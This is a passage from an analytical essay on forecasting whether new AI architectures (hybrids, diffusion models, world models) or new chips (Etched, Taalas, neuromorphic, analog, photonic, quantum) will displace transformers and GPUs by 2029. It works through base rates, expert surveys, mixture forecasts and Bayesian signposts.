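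A milder form of the same idea has advanced much further. A looped transformer runs some of its layers more than once, so it computes for longer before producing each token. According to Raschka's gallery, GLM-5.4, with about 750 billion weights, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. The model still uses attention and produces text token by token, so looping is better counted as a new component inside the transformer. This suggests that internal reasoning is more likely to be added to present models than to replace them.

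### Learning after deployment

Today's language models stop learning when training ends. They can use the information in their context, but their weights stay fixed. A model that learned after deployment would update its weights, or some other lasting memory, during use. This would end the current division between training and use, whatever the model's architecture.

There are practical obstacles. New learning tends to overwrite old, separate users may need separate copies of the weights, and a model that changes after release is no longer the one its developer tested. The closest thing to a result at a stated scale is mvakde's transformer with 28 million weights, which learns from the puzzles it is about to solve. This is practical because retraining it costs $2. Nobody has published a comparable result for a leading language model, so this candidate is also on the first rung.

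Some researchers want to go further and drop human text altogether. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn everything from their own experience, as AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself. Most work lacks the clear rules and clear winner that chess has. The news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that Ineffable has no product and probably won't for quite some time.

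### World models

A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, often in response to an action. Fortune (2026) compares this to a baby's knowledge that a ball behind the couch still exists. Some world models generate video. JEPA, the approach that Yann LeCun developed at Meta, avoids predicting every pixel. An encoder $E$ turns the present scene $x$ into a short list of numbers, and a predictor $P$ uses this and an action $a$ to guess the encoding of the next scene $y$:

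$$\text{error}=\lVert P(E(x),a)-E'(y)\rVert^2$$

If the encoder gave every scene the same numbers, the error would be zero but the model would be useless. To prevent this, $E'$ is a slowly updated copy of $E$ that training does not adjust directly. The encoders are usually transformers, so JEPA, like diffusion, is mainly a new training objective.

The best-known result is from V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model with about 1.2 billion weights. A robot using it moved objects it had never seen before. That is impressive for robotics but far from writing software, and no one has compared the model with a language model on the same task using equal compute. Video-based models are also limited. In Google's Genie 3, an agent can move around for only a few minutes. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that current general-purpose systems were "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".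 OpenAI took almost four years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and it could train on text from the web, whereas world-model companies are paying people to film themselves doing laundry to get training data.

| Candidate | What it would replace | Largest or best-known test | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid models | Most attention layers | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights | 4 |
| Diffusion language models | Training and writing one token at a time | LLaDA2.0, 100 billion | Tested on 2, where they lose |
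| Reasoning in vectors | Reasoning written out as text | BDH-CQ, 150 million | 1 |
| Learning after deployment | Fixed weights | ARC transformer, 28 million | 1 |
| World models such as JEPA | Training on text prediction | V-JEPA 2, 1.2 billion | 1 |

### Money and people

Investors have put large sums into labs that reject the standard approach. According to Transformer, LeCun's AMI Labs raised over $1 billion with no plans for revenue, Silver's Ineffable raised over $1 billion, and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. Odyssey raised $310 million.

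These sums are compatible with very low odds of success. If a company that displaced language models would be worth $500 billion, a $5 billion valuation implies about a 1% chance of that outcome, and less if investors also expect income from lesser successes. Axios' *AI's next act* (2025) reports that World Labs has launched Marble, its first commercial release, which could provide such income. Funding also influences how companies label themselves. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funds.

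The money does change which designs get a serious test. At $3 an hour for an Nvidia H200, the price that Engdahl and colleagues use, $1 billion rents about 330 million chip-hours. At 40% of the chip's peak speed, that is roughly $5\times10^{26}$ operations, enough for one very large training run if the laboratory spends on nothing else. A new laboratory can therefore afford to take a design from the first rung to the third, but it would have little money left to try again if an attempt failed.

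A researcher's departure is evidence of a new result only if it would have been unlikely without one. LeCun had argued against relying on language models for years before he left Meta, so his departure is almost no evidence of one. The same goes for Silver, who has long believed in reinforcement learning. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs his own laboratory, says AI is back in an "age of research", but he has published no design to place on the ladder.

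OpenAI's hiring of Noam Shazeer from Google DeepMind to study new architectures deserves more attention than any other researcher's move. Shazeer co-wrote both the transformer paper and the 2017 paper on mixture-of-experts layers, and OpenAI has the computing power to test his ideas at full scale. The hire shows that OpenAI thinks the search for new architectures is worth an expensive researcher's time, but not that he has found anything. His record includes improving the transformer as well as helping to invent it, so his new work may improve that design rather than replace it.

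### What laboratories keep to themselves

The table of lags uses public dates, but the leading companies do much of their work in secret. A company can develop an idea for a year before publishing it, or never publish it at all. Mixture-of-experts layers are a likely example. Press reports widely claimed that GPT-4 used them when it was released in March 2023, nine months before Mixtral, although OpenAI never confirmed it.

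If secrecy now shortens every lag between first paper and first use by a year, the chance that a successor arriving within two and a half years is still unpublished today rises from 16% to 38%. A forecaster who believes secrecy has this effect should keep more probability for designs she has never heard of, but still give most of it to published ones. Secrets also leak when people like Shazeer change employers, and Chinese laboratories publish detailed accounts of very large models within months of building them.

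A more immediate problem is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the full architecture of their best models, so one of those models may already be a hybrid. A closed model's price and speed on very long texts can suggest that it is a hybrid, because hybrids save the most on such texts. But sparse attention would produce a similar pattern, and prices needn't reflect a company's costs.

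## Judging whether new computing hardware could matter in time

Developers can copy a new architecture at almost no cost, so the transformer went from a paper to a leading model in a year. A new chip takes longer, because engineers have to design it, manufacture it, write software for it and install it in buildings with enough power. These steps also leave public traces, such as funding rounds and order books. According to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Is Moving Deeper Into Intel, AMD Territory*, AMD's general-purpose server processors are reportedly sold out through 2027, and customers are already booking 2028. A forecaster can therefore rule out more possibilities for the chips of 2029 than for the models that will run on them.

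### From the laboratory to the data centre

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) cites estimates that a next-generation chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and that hardware based on new materials needs 10 to 20 years. Both figures for a next-generation chip now look low. Etched, which makes chips for running trained models, says its first rack of servers took three years from scratch (Etched, 2026). Four years is closer, because Etched wrote in June 2024 that it had already spent two years building its chip, and the first rack shipped in July 2026. The company had raised $800 million by the time it announced a working chip, although some of that paid for a factory and a data centre.

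The later stages are getting shorter, if the companies' claims are right. The table below includes Etched's claim about testing, which the Chinese news service 财联社 reports in *AI芯片初创公司Etched估值达210亿美元 量化交易巨头Jane Street成首个客户* (2026). It also includes Nvidia's claim about installing GPUs that arrive already assembled in shipping containers, which comes from AI Central's *Some Assembly Required*.

| Stage | Usual time | Fastest recent claim |
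|---|---|---|
| New material to usable hardware | 10–20 years | – |
| Design of a chip for an existing factory process | 2–3 years | Just under 3 years from first funding (Etched) |
| First test chips to running AI models | 6 months or more | 44 days (Etched) |
| Installation at a site | About 6 months | 14 days (Nvidia) |

There is no typical time for finding customers and adapting their software. The chip company Tenstorrent has had servers on general sale since April 2026, but AI Central notes that the company has not named any customers.

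The obvious obstacle after that is the enormous number of GPUs already in use, but this matters less than it seems. Suppose total computing capacity grows by a factor $g$ each year and nobody retires old chips. If a new technology wins a share $m$ of all the capacity added over $y$ years, its share of the total at the end is

$$s=m\left(1-g^{-y}\right)$$

Genewein and colleagues give growth rates for hardware spending and for computing power per dollar. Multiplied together, these imply that total computing capacity grows by a factor of $g=3.75$ each year. At that pace, 73% of all capacity is less than a year old, and a new type of hardware could reach 10% of the total by making up 14% of one year's additions. If capacity only doubled each year, it would need to make up 20% of the additions.

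The harder part is making that many chips. Etched has built a test cluster in San Jose that draws 2 megawatts, about as much as nine or ten racks of Nvidia's current Vera Rubin system. It has signed contracts worth more than $1 billion. By comparison, Supermicro, which builds servers with chips from Nvidia and other companies, took more than $60 billion in new orders in one quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Super Micro Starts Shipping Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 Racks*.

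GPUs quickly took over AI training around 2012, but only because manufacturers had been making them for video games for decades. A similar surprise would have to come from another device that factories already produce in volume. Flash memory is perhaps the nearest candidate, since engineers can make its cells do analog arithmetic.

### Four alternatives to digital chips

GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips) keep a model's weights in memory and fetch them for each calculation. AI Central's *Hardwired* estimates that AI chips spend roughly 90% of their energy moving data. Three of the four main alternatives could save much of that energy.

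Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by putting memory next to many small processing units, which send a pulse only when they have something to pass on and use very little power the rest of the time. In 2025, researchers ran a language model with 370 million weights on Intel's Loihi 2 chip and reported up to three times the speed of a transformer on a small GPU for portable devices, at half the energy. The language model Kimi K3 has more than 7,000 times as many weights. Nobody has yet shown that a model suited to neuromorphic chips can match a leading transformer, or built a neuromorphic system big enough to test this.

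Analog in-memory computing stores each weight as the electrical conductance $G_{ij}$ of a cell in a grid. Engineers apply the inputs as voltages $V_i$, and the current on each output wire is

$$I_j=\sum_i G_{ij}V_i$$

The grid thus multiplies a whole matrix by a list of numbers in one step, without moving the weights. But conductances are noisy and drift over time. In 2025, IBM researchers retrained Phi-3-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion weights, to tolerate such noise, and it did about as well as a version with its weights rounded to 4 bits. They simulated the noise, however, and a chip that holds billions of weights and keeps them accurate still has to be built. Attention is also hard to run on these grids, because it multiplies keys and values that change with every text, and rewriting analog cells is slow.

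Photonic chips encode numbers in light and multiply them as the light passes through tiny optical circuits. The company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* in April 2025 that its photonic processor could run an image-recognition network, the 2018 language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games, with accuracy close to that of ordinary chips. But light is hard to store and two beams barely affect each other, so electronics still has to handle memory and much of the remaining arithmetic. Every conversion between light and electricity uses energy, and nobody has shown that a whole photonic system, conversions included, can run a large model on less energy than a GPU.

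Describing the joint state of $n$ qubits in a quantum computer takes $2^n$ numbers, but measuring them returns only $n$ bits. A quantum computer therefore helps only with problems for which somebody has found a way to concentrate the answer in those bits. Researchers have trained small quantum circuits as parts of classifiers, but no quantum computer has run anything like a leading language model. Researchers still lack reliable error correction, a fast way to load large amounts of data and an algorithm that would make the effort worthwhile.

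### Brooks's predictions to 2036

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Rodney Brooks reprints two relevant predictions he made in March 2025. He expects the quantum computers that succeed to emulate physical systems directly, like "21st century analog computers", and to matter mainly for materials and physics. He also expects small but important academic work on "neuralish" systems that go well beyond today's artificial neurons, with several candidates but no clear winner by 2036.

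Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, supports the first prediction with quantum computers' record on factoring. A quantum computer factored 15, a four-bit number, in 2001, and by late 2024 the record was 35 bits. An ordinary supercomputer imitating a quantum one had factored a 39-bit number. The factoring record is a weak basis for extrapolation because reliable error correction would change the rate of progress. Brooks doubts that a new correction method can reach production within ten years. He may be too pessimistic, because Google showed in late 2024 that errors can fall as engineers use more qubits to protect each piece of data. Even if he is, language models would still need an algorithm that nobody has in order to benefit from quantum hardware.

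The second prediction is about neuron models and training methods, not chips, so it bears on neuromorphic hardware only indirectly. Brooks observes that the basic artificial neuron dates from between 1943 and 1960, and that high training costs give companies a strong reason to replace it. But he thinks turning laboratory work into something that scales takes much longer than people assume. He gives no probability, but if he were 85% sure that no winner will emerge in the decade, a constant hazard rate would imply about a 4% chance of one emerging in any two and a half years of it. He would presumably go lower for the early years.

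### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for when a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but processors then were poor at multiplying large matrices, and the field did not widely accept deep networks until about 2012. That year Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another group solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

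The lottery can hide the merits of a new architecture even from people who test it fairly. If a design needs half as many operations as a transformer for the same result, but GPUs run those operations at only 40% of the speed, it takes 25% longer to train, and most developers would drop it. Hooker describes something like this with capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to help computers recognise objects from new angles, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. When a paper claims a win at equal training computation, a forecaster should check whether it counts operations or hours on a real chip. A design that wins only when operations are counted probably won't take over within three years.

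It's easy to blame the hardware lottery for too much. Most text diffusion models are transformers inside, so chips tuned for transformers suit them well. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that these chips may hold diffusion models back, but faster hardware wouldn't remove the extra operations they need for training. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

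To weaken the hardware lottery, Hooker suggests software that adapts one program to many kinds of chip, and reconfigurable chips, though she says these are still painful to program. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available, which would also help to create a market for it. Researchers can also reshape an idea to suit existing chips, as Mamba-2's designers did when they rewrote most of its recurrent update as matrix multiplication. Only this last remedy doesn't depend on new hardware or tools, so it is the most likely to help a new architecture before 2029.

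### Chips as wagers

According to a 2020 estimate that Hooker cites, custom hardware pays off only if it is used for more than three years. A company that builds a chip for one architecture is therefore betting that the architecture will stay in use throughout development and for at least three years afterward. Etched made this bet in 2024 with Sohu, a chip that could run transformers but not recurrent networks. *Etched Sohu Commits Transformers to Silicon* (xpu.pub, 2024) quotes what Etched's chief executive, Gavin Uberti, told Bloomberg: "If transformers go away…we'll be hosed." If development takes four years, use lasts three, and a new leading architecture appears every 15 years on average, the chance of a replacement in that time is $1-e^{-7/15}$, or 37%.

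Etched no longer relies only on transformers. Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*, writes that it moved to chips that support a variety of architectures, and Etched said in June 2026 that its systems were running Mamba as well as transformers. Etched hasn't made its reasons public, but hybrids such as Kimi K3 may have been reason enough, since they need chips that can run recurrent layers. The change is mild evidence that people with a lot of money at stake didn't want to depend on pure transformers.

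Taalas, also from Toronto, makes a narrower bet by building the weights of a single model permanently into the chip, so customers can't replace the model with a software update. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, and that Taalas needs about two months to prepare a new version for the factory. Taalas is therefore betting mostly that customers will keep the same model for a year or two.

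Taalas says its first chip, HC1, produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, 73 times as many as an Nvidia H200. The company measured both speeds itself. A GPU can serve many users at once, so the difference in total output is probably much smaller. HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and Taalas admits that rounding the weights to 3 and 6 bits made it somewhat worse. The next chip, HC2, is for models of about 20 billion weights. At 20 billion weights per chip, Kimi K3 would need about 140 chips.

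As of late November 2026, these products stand as follows.

| Company | Shipped or running | Announced only |
|---|---|---|
| Etched | One rack at the trading firm Jane Street, which also led its August funding round; a test cluster | Over $1 billion in contracts; "gigawatt-scale" in 2027 |
| Taalas | HC1, which it calls a technology demonstrator, in a trial service | A leading model on HC2, planned for this winter |
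| AMD, with Taalas technology | Nothing | Systems that combine Taalas chips with AMD's GPUs, with no date |

AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November for up to $2.9 billion, $1.4 billion of which depends on conditions, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). AMD plans to use Taalas's chips alongside its own GPUs. Nvidia similarly licensed technology from the inference-chip company Groq, reportedly for $20 billion. Successful specialised chips may therefore reach customers as parts of GPU systems, which would make it harder to tell what share of the work they do.

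### Putting a probability on it

Suppose the question is whether a technology unlike GPUs will do at least 10% of leading AI work by 1 June 2029.

1. Define the technology and the work. "Unlike GPUs" could mean anything that isn't a digital chip, or it could include specialised digital chips such as Etched's. It shouldn't simply mean chips from outside Nvidia. AI Central reports that a Chinese laboratory trained a model with 1.6 trillion weights outside the Western supply chain, but that alone doesn't make its chips a different technology. The work could be all the computation, for training and inference, at five named developers. Counting tokens instead would favour chips that run small models.

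2. Work backwards from the date. A technology that needs a year of large sales must be in mass production by June 2028, so it needs a working chip by about mid-2027. With three or four years for design, the project must have begun by 2024.

3. Estimate the chance of each remaining step, given that the earlier ones succeed. The last step is winning the necessary share of new capacity, here 14%.

4. Add something for a surprise, such as a secret project or a new use for a mass-produced device.

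For neuromorphic, analog, photonic and quantum computing together, one might give a 3% chance that some system can run a leading model by mid-2028, a 30% chance that a large developer then adopts it, and a 10% chance that it then accounts for 14% of new capacity. The product is 0.09%. Adding 0.3% for surprises gives about 0.4%.

Specialised digital chips are much further along. Suppose there is a 90% chance that at least one type can run leading models at full scale by mid-2028, a 50% chance that a leading developer then adopts it widely, and, if so, a 10% chance that it makes up 14% of new capacity. The chance of all three is then 4.5%. The 10% is low because these chips are for inference. If inference is half of all the work, they would need 28% of new inference capacity to reach 14% overall.

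If lowering the threshold from 10% to 1% of the work raises the chance of the last step to 60% for both groups, the forecast for specialised digital chips rises from 4.5% to 27%, while the forecast for the four non-digital technologies stays below 1%. These inputs are judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably double or halve most of them. Doubling all three inputs for the non-digital technologies would still leave their chance of reaching 10% of the work at about 1%.

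## Combining the evidence and updating it

By this point, a forecaster has a base rate for new architectures, two slopes for the time horizon that give very different figures for 2028, and a view of which designs and chips could be ready. To combine these into one probability, she can make a forecast for each plausible scenario and take a weighted average. Expert opinion helps less in choosing the weights than one would hope.

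### Is the current approach enough?

The most quoted survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which received 475 responses for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work). Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presents this as a finding about large language models, but the question covered all current AI approaches.

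About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. They could choose which topics to answer, and about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied systems. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people, and the sampling error would be five to seven points. The respondents' outlook matters more than the sampling error. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 62% thought that symbolic techniques (explicit rules and logic) would have to supply at least half of what human-level reasoning needs. Probably few of the people who train the largest models would agree.

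The survey also took place when the field was pessimistic. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise the report, told Live Science that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". Some respondents pointed out that GPT-5 had still not been released. It was released five months after the report, and by Epoch AI's index the best models had been improving faster since April 2024 than they had before.

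A bigger problem for a short-range forecast is that the question has no date. Someone can believe that scaling won't lead to AGI and also that transformers will lead until 2040. Suppose a forecaster took the 76% as the probability that AGI requires a paradigm shift (a dubious step, since it is a share of people) and thought that such a shift was 20 years away on average. With a constant hazard rate, the chance of it happening within two and a half years would be

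$$0.76\times\left(1-e^{-2.5/20}\right)\approx 9\%$$

If she thought it was eight years away on average, she would get 20%. The survey can't help her choose between the two.

Even if the present recipe isn't enough for human-level AGI, that doesn't mean the transformer is about to be replaced, because engineers could fill all the gaps researchers have identified and still have a transformer. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the recipe won't reach human-level AGI. They list missing ingredients such as continual learning, much longer context and sound decisions in interactive settings, which large groups of researchers are already trying to add to frontier models. The AAAI panel identified similar gaps, including long-term planning, continuous learning and memory for particular episodes, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language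 models achieving AGI*.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more careful exercise, in which a panel of AI researchers, economists, other specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) gives probabilities on questions with set dates. Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives highlights of the fourth wave, which are about coding tests, hiring, company valuations and data centres. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth wave, which covered AGI dates and METR's time horizon. None of these questions is about architecture.

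In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance of this by 2040. In their written explanations, most panelists with high forecasts thought improved versions of today's language models would be enough, while many with low forecasts thought the approach was fundamentally incapable of it. Such forecasts therefore already reflect beliefs about architecture, but the median alone doesn't show what those beliefs are.

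In a talk at Stanford in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would bet that there is "another new architecture to find", with as big a gain over transformers as transformers had over LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them. Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as an admission that the current approach won't reach AGI, but that reading is hard to sustain. Altman was answering a question about which area of AI research people now underestimate. In the same talk he told second-year students that they would graduate into a world with AGI, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports that he also said at Stanford that betting against the scaling of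 language models seemed "quite misguided".

He seems to think that present methods will reach AGI and that something better also exists. He added that models are now clever enough to help look for it, which would be a reason to raise the hazard rate for new architectures. But he gave no date, so he could still be right if it weren't found until 2045.

### Why many experts count as few

Experts read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose each of $n$ experts gives an estimate whose error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

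$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. With a correlation of 0.3, 475 experts count as about three independent ones. That 0.3 is only a guess, since no one has measured the correlation for opinions about AI architecture, but even at 0.1 the 475 would count as about ten.

The same caution applies to agreement between methods. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier AGI. They think this agreement strengthens the evidence, but add that all the methods share serious limitations. I expect it to strengthen the evidence only a little, because the people in the surveys and markets have read about the computing-power models.

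Sarma and colleagues observe, however, that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, according to Murphy and colleagues, about half of the variance in forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, a typical expert's own range is only about 70% as wide as the range for the whole panel. Someone who consults a single expert will therefore be too confident, even if that expert is honest about her uncertainty.

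Financial interest is a separate reason to give a forecast less weight. Russell told Live Science that AI companies have invested too much to admit a mistake. The Stanford Daily cites a report from September 2025 that OpenAI expected to burn through about $115 billion by 2029, and it has to raise much of that from people who believe in its approach. Critics have a stake too. Marcus has argued since 2022 that scaling won't be enough, and professors who can't afford large training runs would matter more if progress depended more on new ideas than on bigger computers.

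A statement is weak evidence if the speaker would probably have made it anyway. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Altman would make his remark about a new architecture if one were close, and a 60% chance if not. The remark then multiplies the odds of a shift by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, which raises a forecast of 10% to 13%. Costly actions, such as Etched's move away from transformer-only chips, are better evidence.

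Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The advice is sensible but hard to follow. Their own report states that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its first draft.

### A mixture forecast

One example question is whether the best AI model will have a 50% time horizon of more than 1,000 hours, about half a working year, at the end of 2028. That is far above METR's reliable range in mid-2026, so the question needs a rule for what happens if nobody can measure the answer, and in this example the rule is that the judge cancels the question.

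A mixture forecast divides the future into branches that don't overlap. If branch $i$ has probability $w_i$, and the chance of a yes within it is $p_i$, the forecast is

$$P=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

The table has four branches. In the first, the horizon keeps doubling about every seven months, and in the second, about every four. In an upward shift, a new architecture or training method lifts the horizon well above both trends. In a stall, growth falls well below them, whether because money or chips run short, developers pause, or reinforcement learning yields little further improvement. All the weights and chances are illustrative.

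| Branch | Weight | Over 1,000 hours | Over 10,000 hours | Under 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow trend | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Fast trend | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Upward shift | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Stall | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.85 |
| **All four branches** | 1.00 | **51%** | **10%** | **13%** |
| **The two trends alone** | – | **52%** | **6%** | **5.5%** |

For 1,000 hours the sum is $0.035+0.3825+0.09+0.002$, or 51%. Removing the last two branches, shifts and stalls, and dividing by the remaining weight of 0.80 gives 52%. Their effects almost cancel, so someone who cared only about this threshold could have ignored both.

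The upward shift and the stall don't cancel at the extremes. The chance that the horizon ends up outside the range from 100 to 10,000 hours is 12% with the trends alone and 23% with all four branches. The upward shift accounts for half of the chance of exceeding 10,000 hours, and the stall for about two-thirds of the chance of staying under 100. Allowing for a paradigm shift therefore mainly widens the tails, which matters most to people whose plans fail at the extremes, such as a regulator whose rules assume that AI can't do years of work unsupervised, or an investor who has borrowed to build data centres.

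The inputs are invented but not arbitrary. Starting from 16 hours in mid-2026, the slow trend leads to about 310 hours and the fast one to about 2,900. The chances in those two rows roughly fit an 80% interval that extends three- to fourfold either side of each figure. The interval based on Farmer and Lafond's data was wider, about tenfold each way. A narrower interval makes sense within a branch because the choice between branches now accounts for much of the uncertainty about the slope.

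The size of an upward shift is harder to judge, but Altman's comparison allows a rough estimate. Suppose the next architecture is 30 times more efficient, the figure used earlier to illustrate the transformer's contribution. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, that gain equals about a year and a half of extra progress. If time horizons keep pace with effective computing power, the slow trend would then reach about 1,800 hours by the end of 2028 and the fast trend about 63,000. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is just over 10,000, which is the basis for the 0.50 in the table. This estimate generously assumes that the whole gain arrives before the end of 2028.

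The branch gets a weight of 0.10, slightly below the 13–27% starting estimate for a new leading architecture. The weight is lower because a new architecture could take the lead by being cheaper to run, as hybrids might, without any unusual effect on the time horizon. It could also take the lead too late in the period to matter. Including new training methods, which the architecture estimate leaves out, pushes the weight up. METR measured the fast slope while developers were adopting reasoning models, so the fast trend already includes one shift. To avoid double counting, the branch should cover only gains beyond that.

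The forecast for 1,000 hours depends more on the choice between the fast and slow trends than on shifts. Moving 0.10 of weight from the fast trend to the slow one lowers the forecast by 7.5 percentage points. Doubling the weight of the upward shift, and shrinking the other weights in proportion, raises it by about four points. The forecast for 10,000 hours depends more on the upward shift. Doubling the shift's weight raises that forecast from 10% to 14%, while moving 0.10 of weight between the trends changes it by less than a point.

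The forecaster should publish the branches along with the average, since 51% alone sounds like ignorance when she has a fairly definite view within each branch. This partly supports the advice of Sarma and colleagues that planners use forecasts to lay out scenarios worth preparing for, and spend less time debating precise probabilities. Some would drop the average altogether, but a planner who can prepare properly for only two of the four branches needs weights to decide which two.

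### Signposts

A signpost is an observation, named in advance, that would change the forecast by a stated amount. Its strength is a ratio: how likely the observation is if a shift is under way, divided by how likely it is if not. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by this ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{shift}\mid\text{signpost})}{P(\text{no shift}\mid\text{signpost})}=\frac{P(\text{signpost}\mid\text{shift})}{P(\text{signpost}\mid\text{no shift})}\times\frac{P(\text{shift})}{P(\text{no shift})}$$

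A 10% forecast means odds of 1 to 9. If a signpost is four times as likely when a shift is under way as when one isn't, seeing it changes the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. The probabilities of the other three branches shrink in proportion. In the example, the chance of exceeding 1,000 hours rises from 51% to 60%, the chance of exceeding 10,000 nearly doubles to 19%, and the chance of staying under 100 falls from 13% to 11%.

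If the signpost doesn't appear by its deadline, that is also evidence, though usually weaker. Suppose it had a 40% chance of appearing with a shift under way and a 10% chance otherwise. Its absence multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.9, which lowers the forecast from 10% to about 7%. Before the deadline, there is a 13% chance that the forecast will rise to 31% and an 87% chance that it will fall to 7%, so its expected value is still 10%. A forecaster who expects her next signpost to raise her forecast on average has made a mistake and should raise it now.

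A forecast needs a deadline, or the absence of the predicted development will never count against it. The forum post *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* sets a good example by predicting that within six months, research on models that keep learning in use will produce a small model at about GPT-4's level. The prediction may be badly overconfident, but readers can check it once the six months have passed.

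The table lists some possible signposts for the upward shift, as of late November 2026. The ratios are again illustrative, and the last column starts from 10% in each row.

| Signpost | Deadline | Ratio | Chance of a shift if it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with no attention layers reaches the top ten of LMArena's Text Arena | 31 December 2027 | 8 | 47% |
| An independent group finds that a new design needs at most half the computation of a well-tuned transformer at three training budgets, and that the gain doesn't shrink with scale | 30 June 2027 | 4 | 31% |
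| OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sells a general model whose weights keep changing as it learns in use | 31 December 2027 | 3 | 25% |
| A developer other than Moonshot releases a hybrid with more than a trillion weights | 30 June 2027 | 1.5 | 14% |
| A new company announces a "post-transformer" model without releasing weights or independent tests | 30 June 2027 | 1.1 | 11% |

A leading model without attention has a high likelihood ratio because it would break so sharply with the record. A large hybrid has a low ratio because hybrids mainly save memory, so one would be only weak evidence of a jump in the time horizon. It would be strong evidence about architecture, though, and a forecaster working on the "minority" question about attention layers should react to it much more. Announcements without weights or tests also have a low ratio, because they appear whether or not a shift is coming.

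When two signposts both appear, the second usually adds less evidence than it would alone, because the two are rarely independent. If the first two in the table both appeared and were independent, the odds would rise 32-fold, to a probability of 78%. But a design that has done well in a scaling study is likely to attract a company willing to train a large version, even if the design later disappoints. The ratio for the second signpost should therefore be estimated assuming the first has already appeared. If that ratio is 2 instead of 8, the probability is 47%.

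Sarma and colleagues propose triggers based on capability itself. They suggest that planners revise their longer timelines if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Neither trigger has a deadline, but we can use the trends to estimate a date for the first. If "several weeks" starts at 80 working hours, the fast trend reaches that length about nine months after mid-2026, and the slow trend about 16 months after. Reaching 80 hours by 30 June 2027 would favour the fast trend, and failing to reach it by the end of 2027 would count against the fast trend.

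For the 1,000-hour question, a plain measurement of the trend is a better signpost than any news about architecture. By the end of 2027 the slow trend would be at about 95 hours and the fast one at about 360. Suppose the measured horizon then lies between 60 and 150 hours, and that the chance of this was 0.50 on the slow trend, 0.10 on the fast one, 0.05 with an upward shift and 0.20 in a stall. Multiplying these by the original weights and rescaling so that they add up to one gives

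| Branch | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Slow trend | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Fast trend | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Upward shift | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Stall | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The forecast for 1,000 hours drops from 51% to 25%. It should drop further, because the chances within the branches also change. Starting from 100 hours, even the fast trend would need 13 months to reach 1,000, so the 0.85 chance given to that branch is now much too high.

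It's important to write the ratios down before the news arrives, because afterwards it is easy to decide that a striking result was bound to be decisive or that a disappointing one never mattered. How often to review the forecast depends on how fast AI is changing. Sarma and colleagues think annual reviews would be too slow if very capable systems could arrive in the late 2020s. For a forecast that ends in 2028, a review every three months seems reasonable.

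### Can anyone forecast a paradigm shift?

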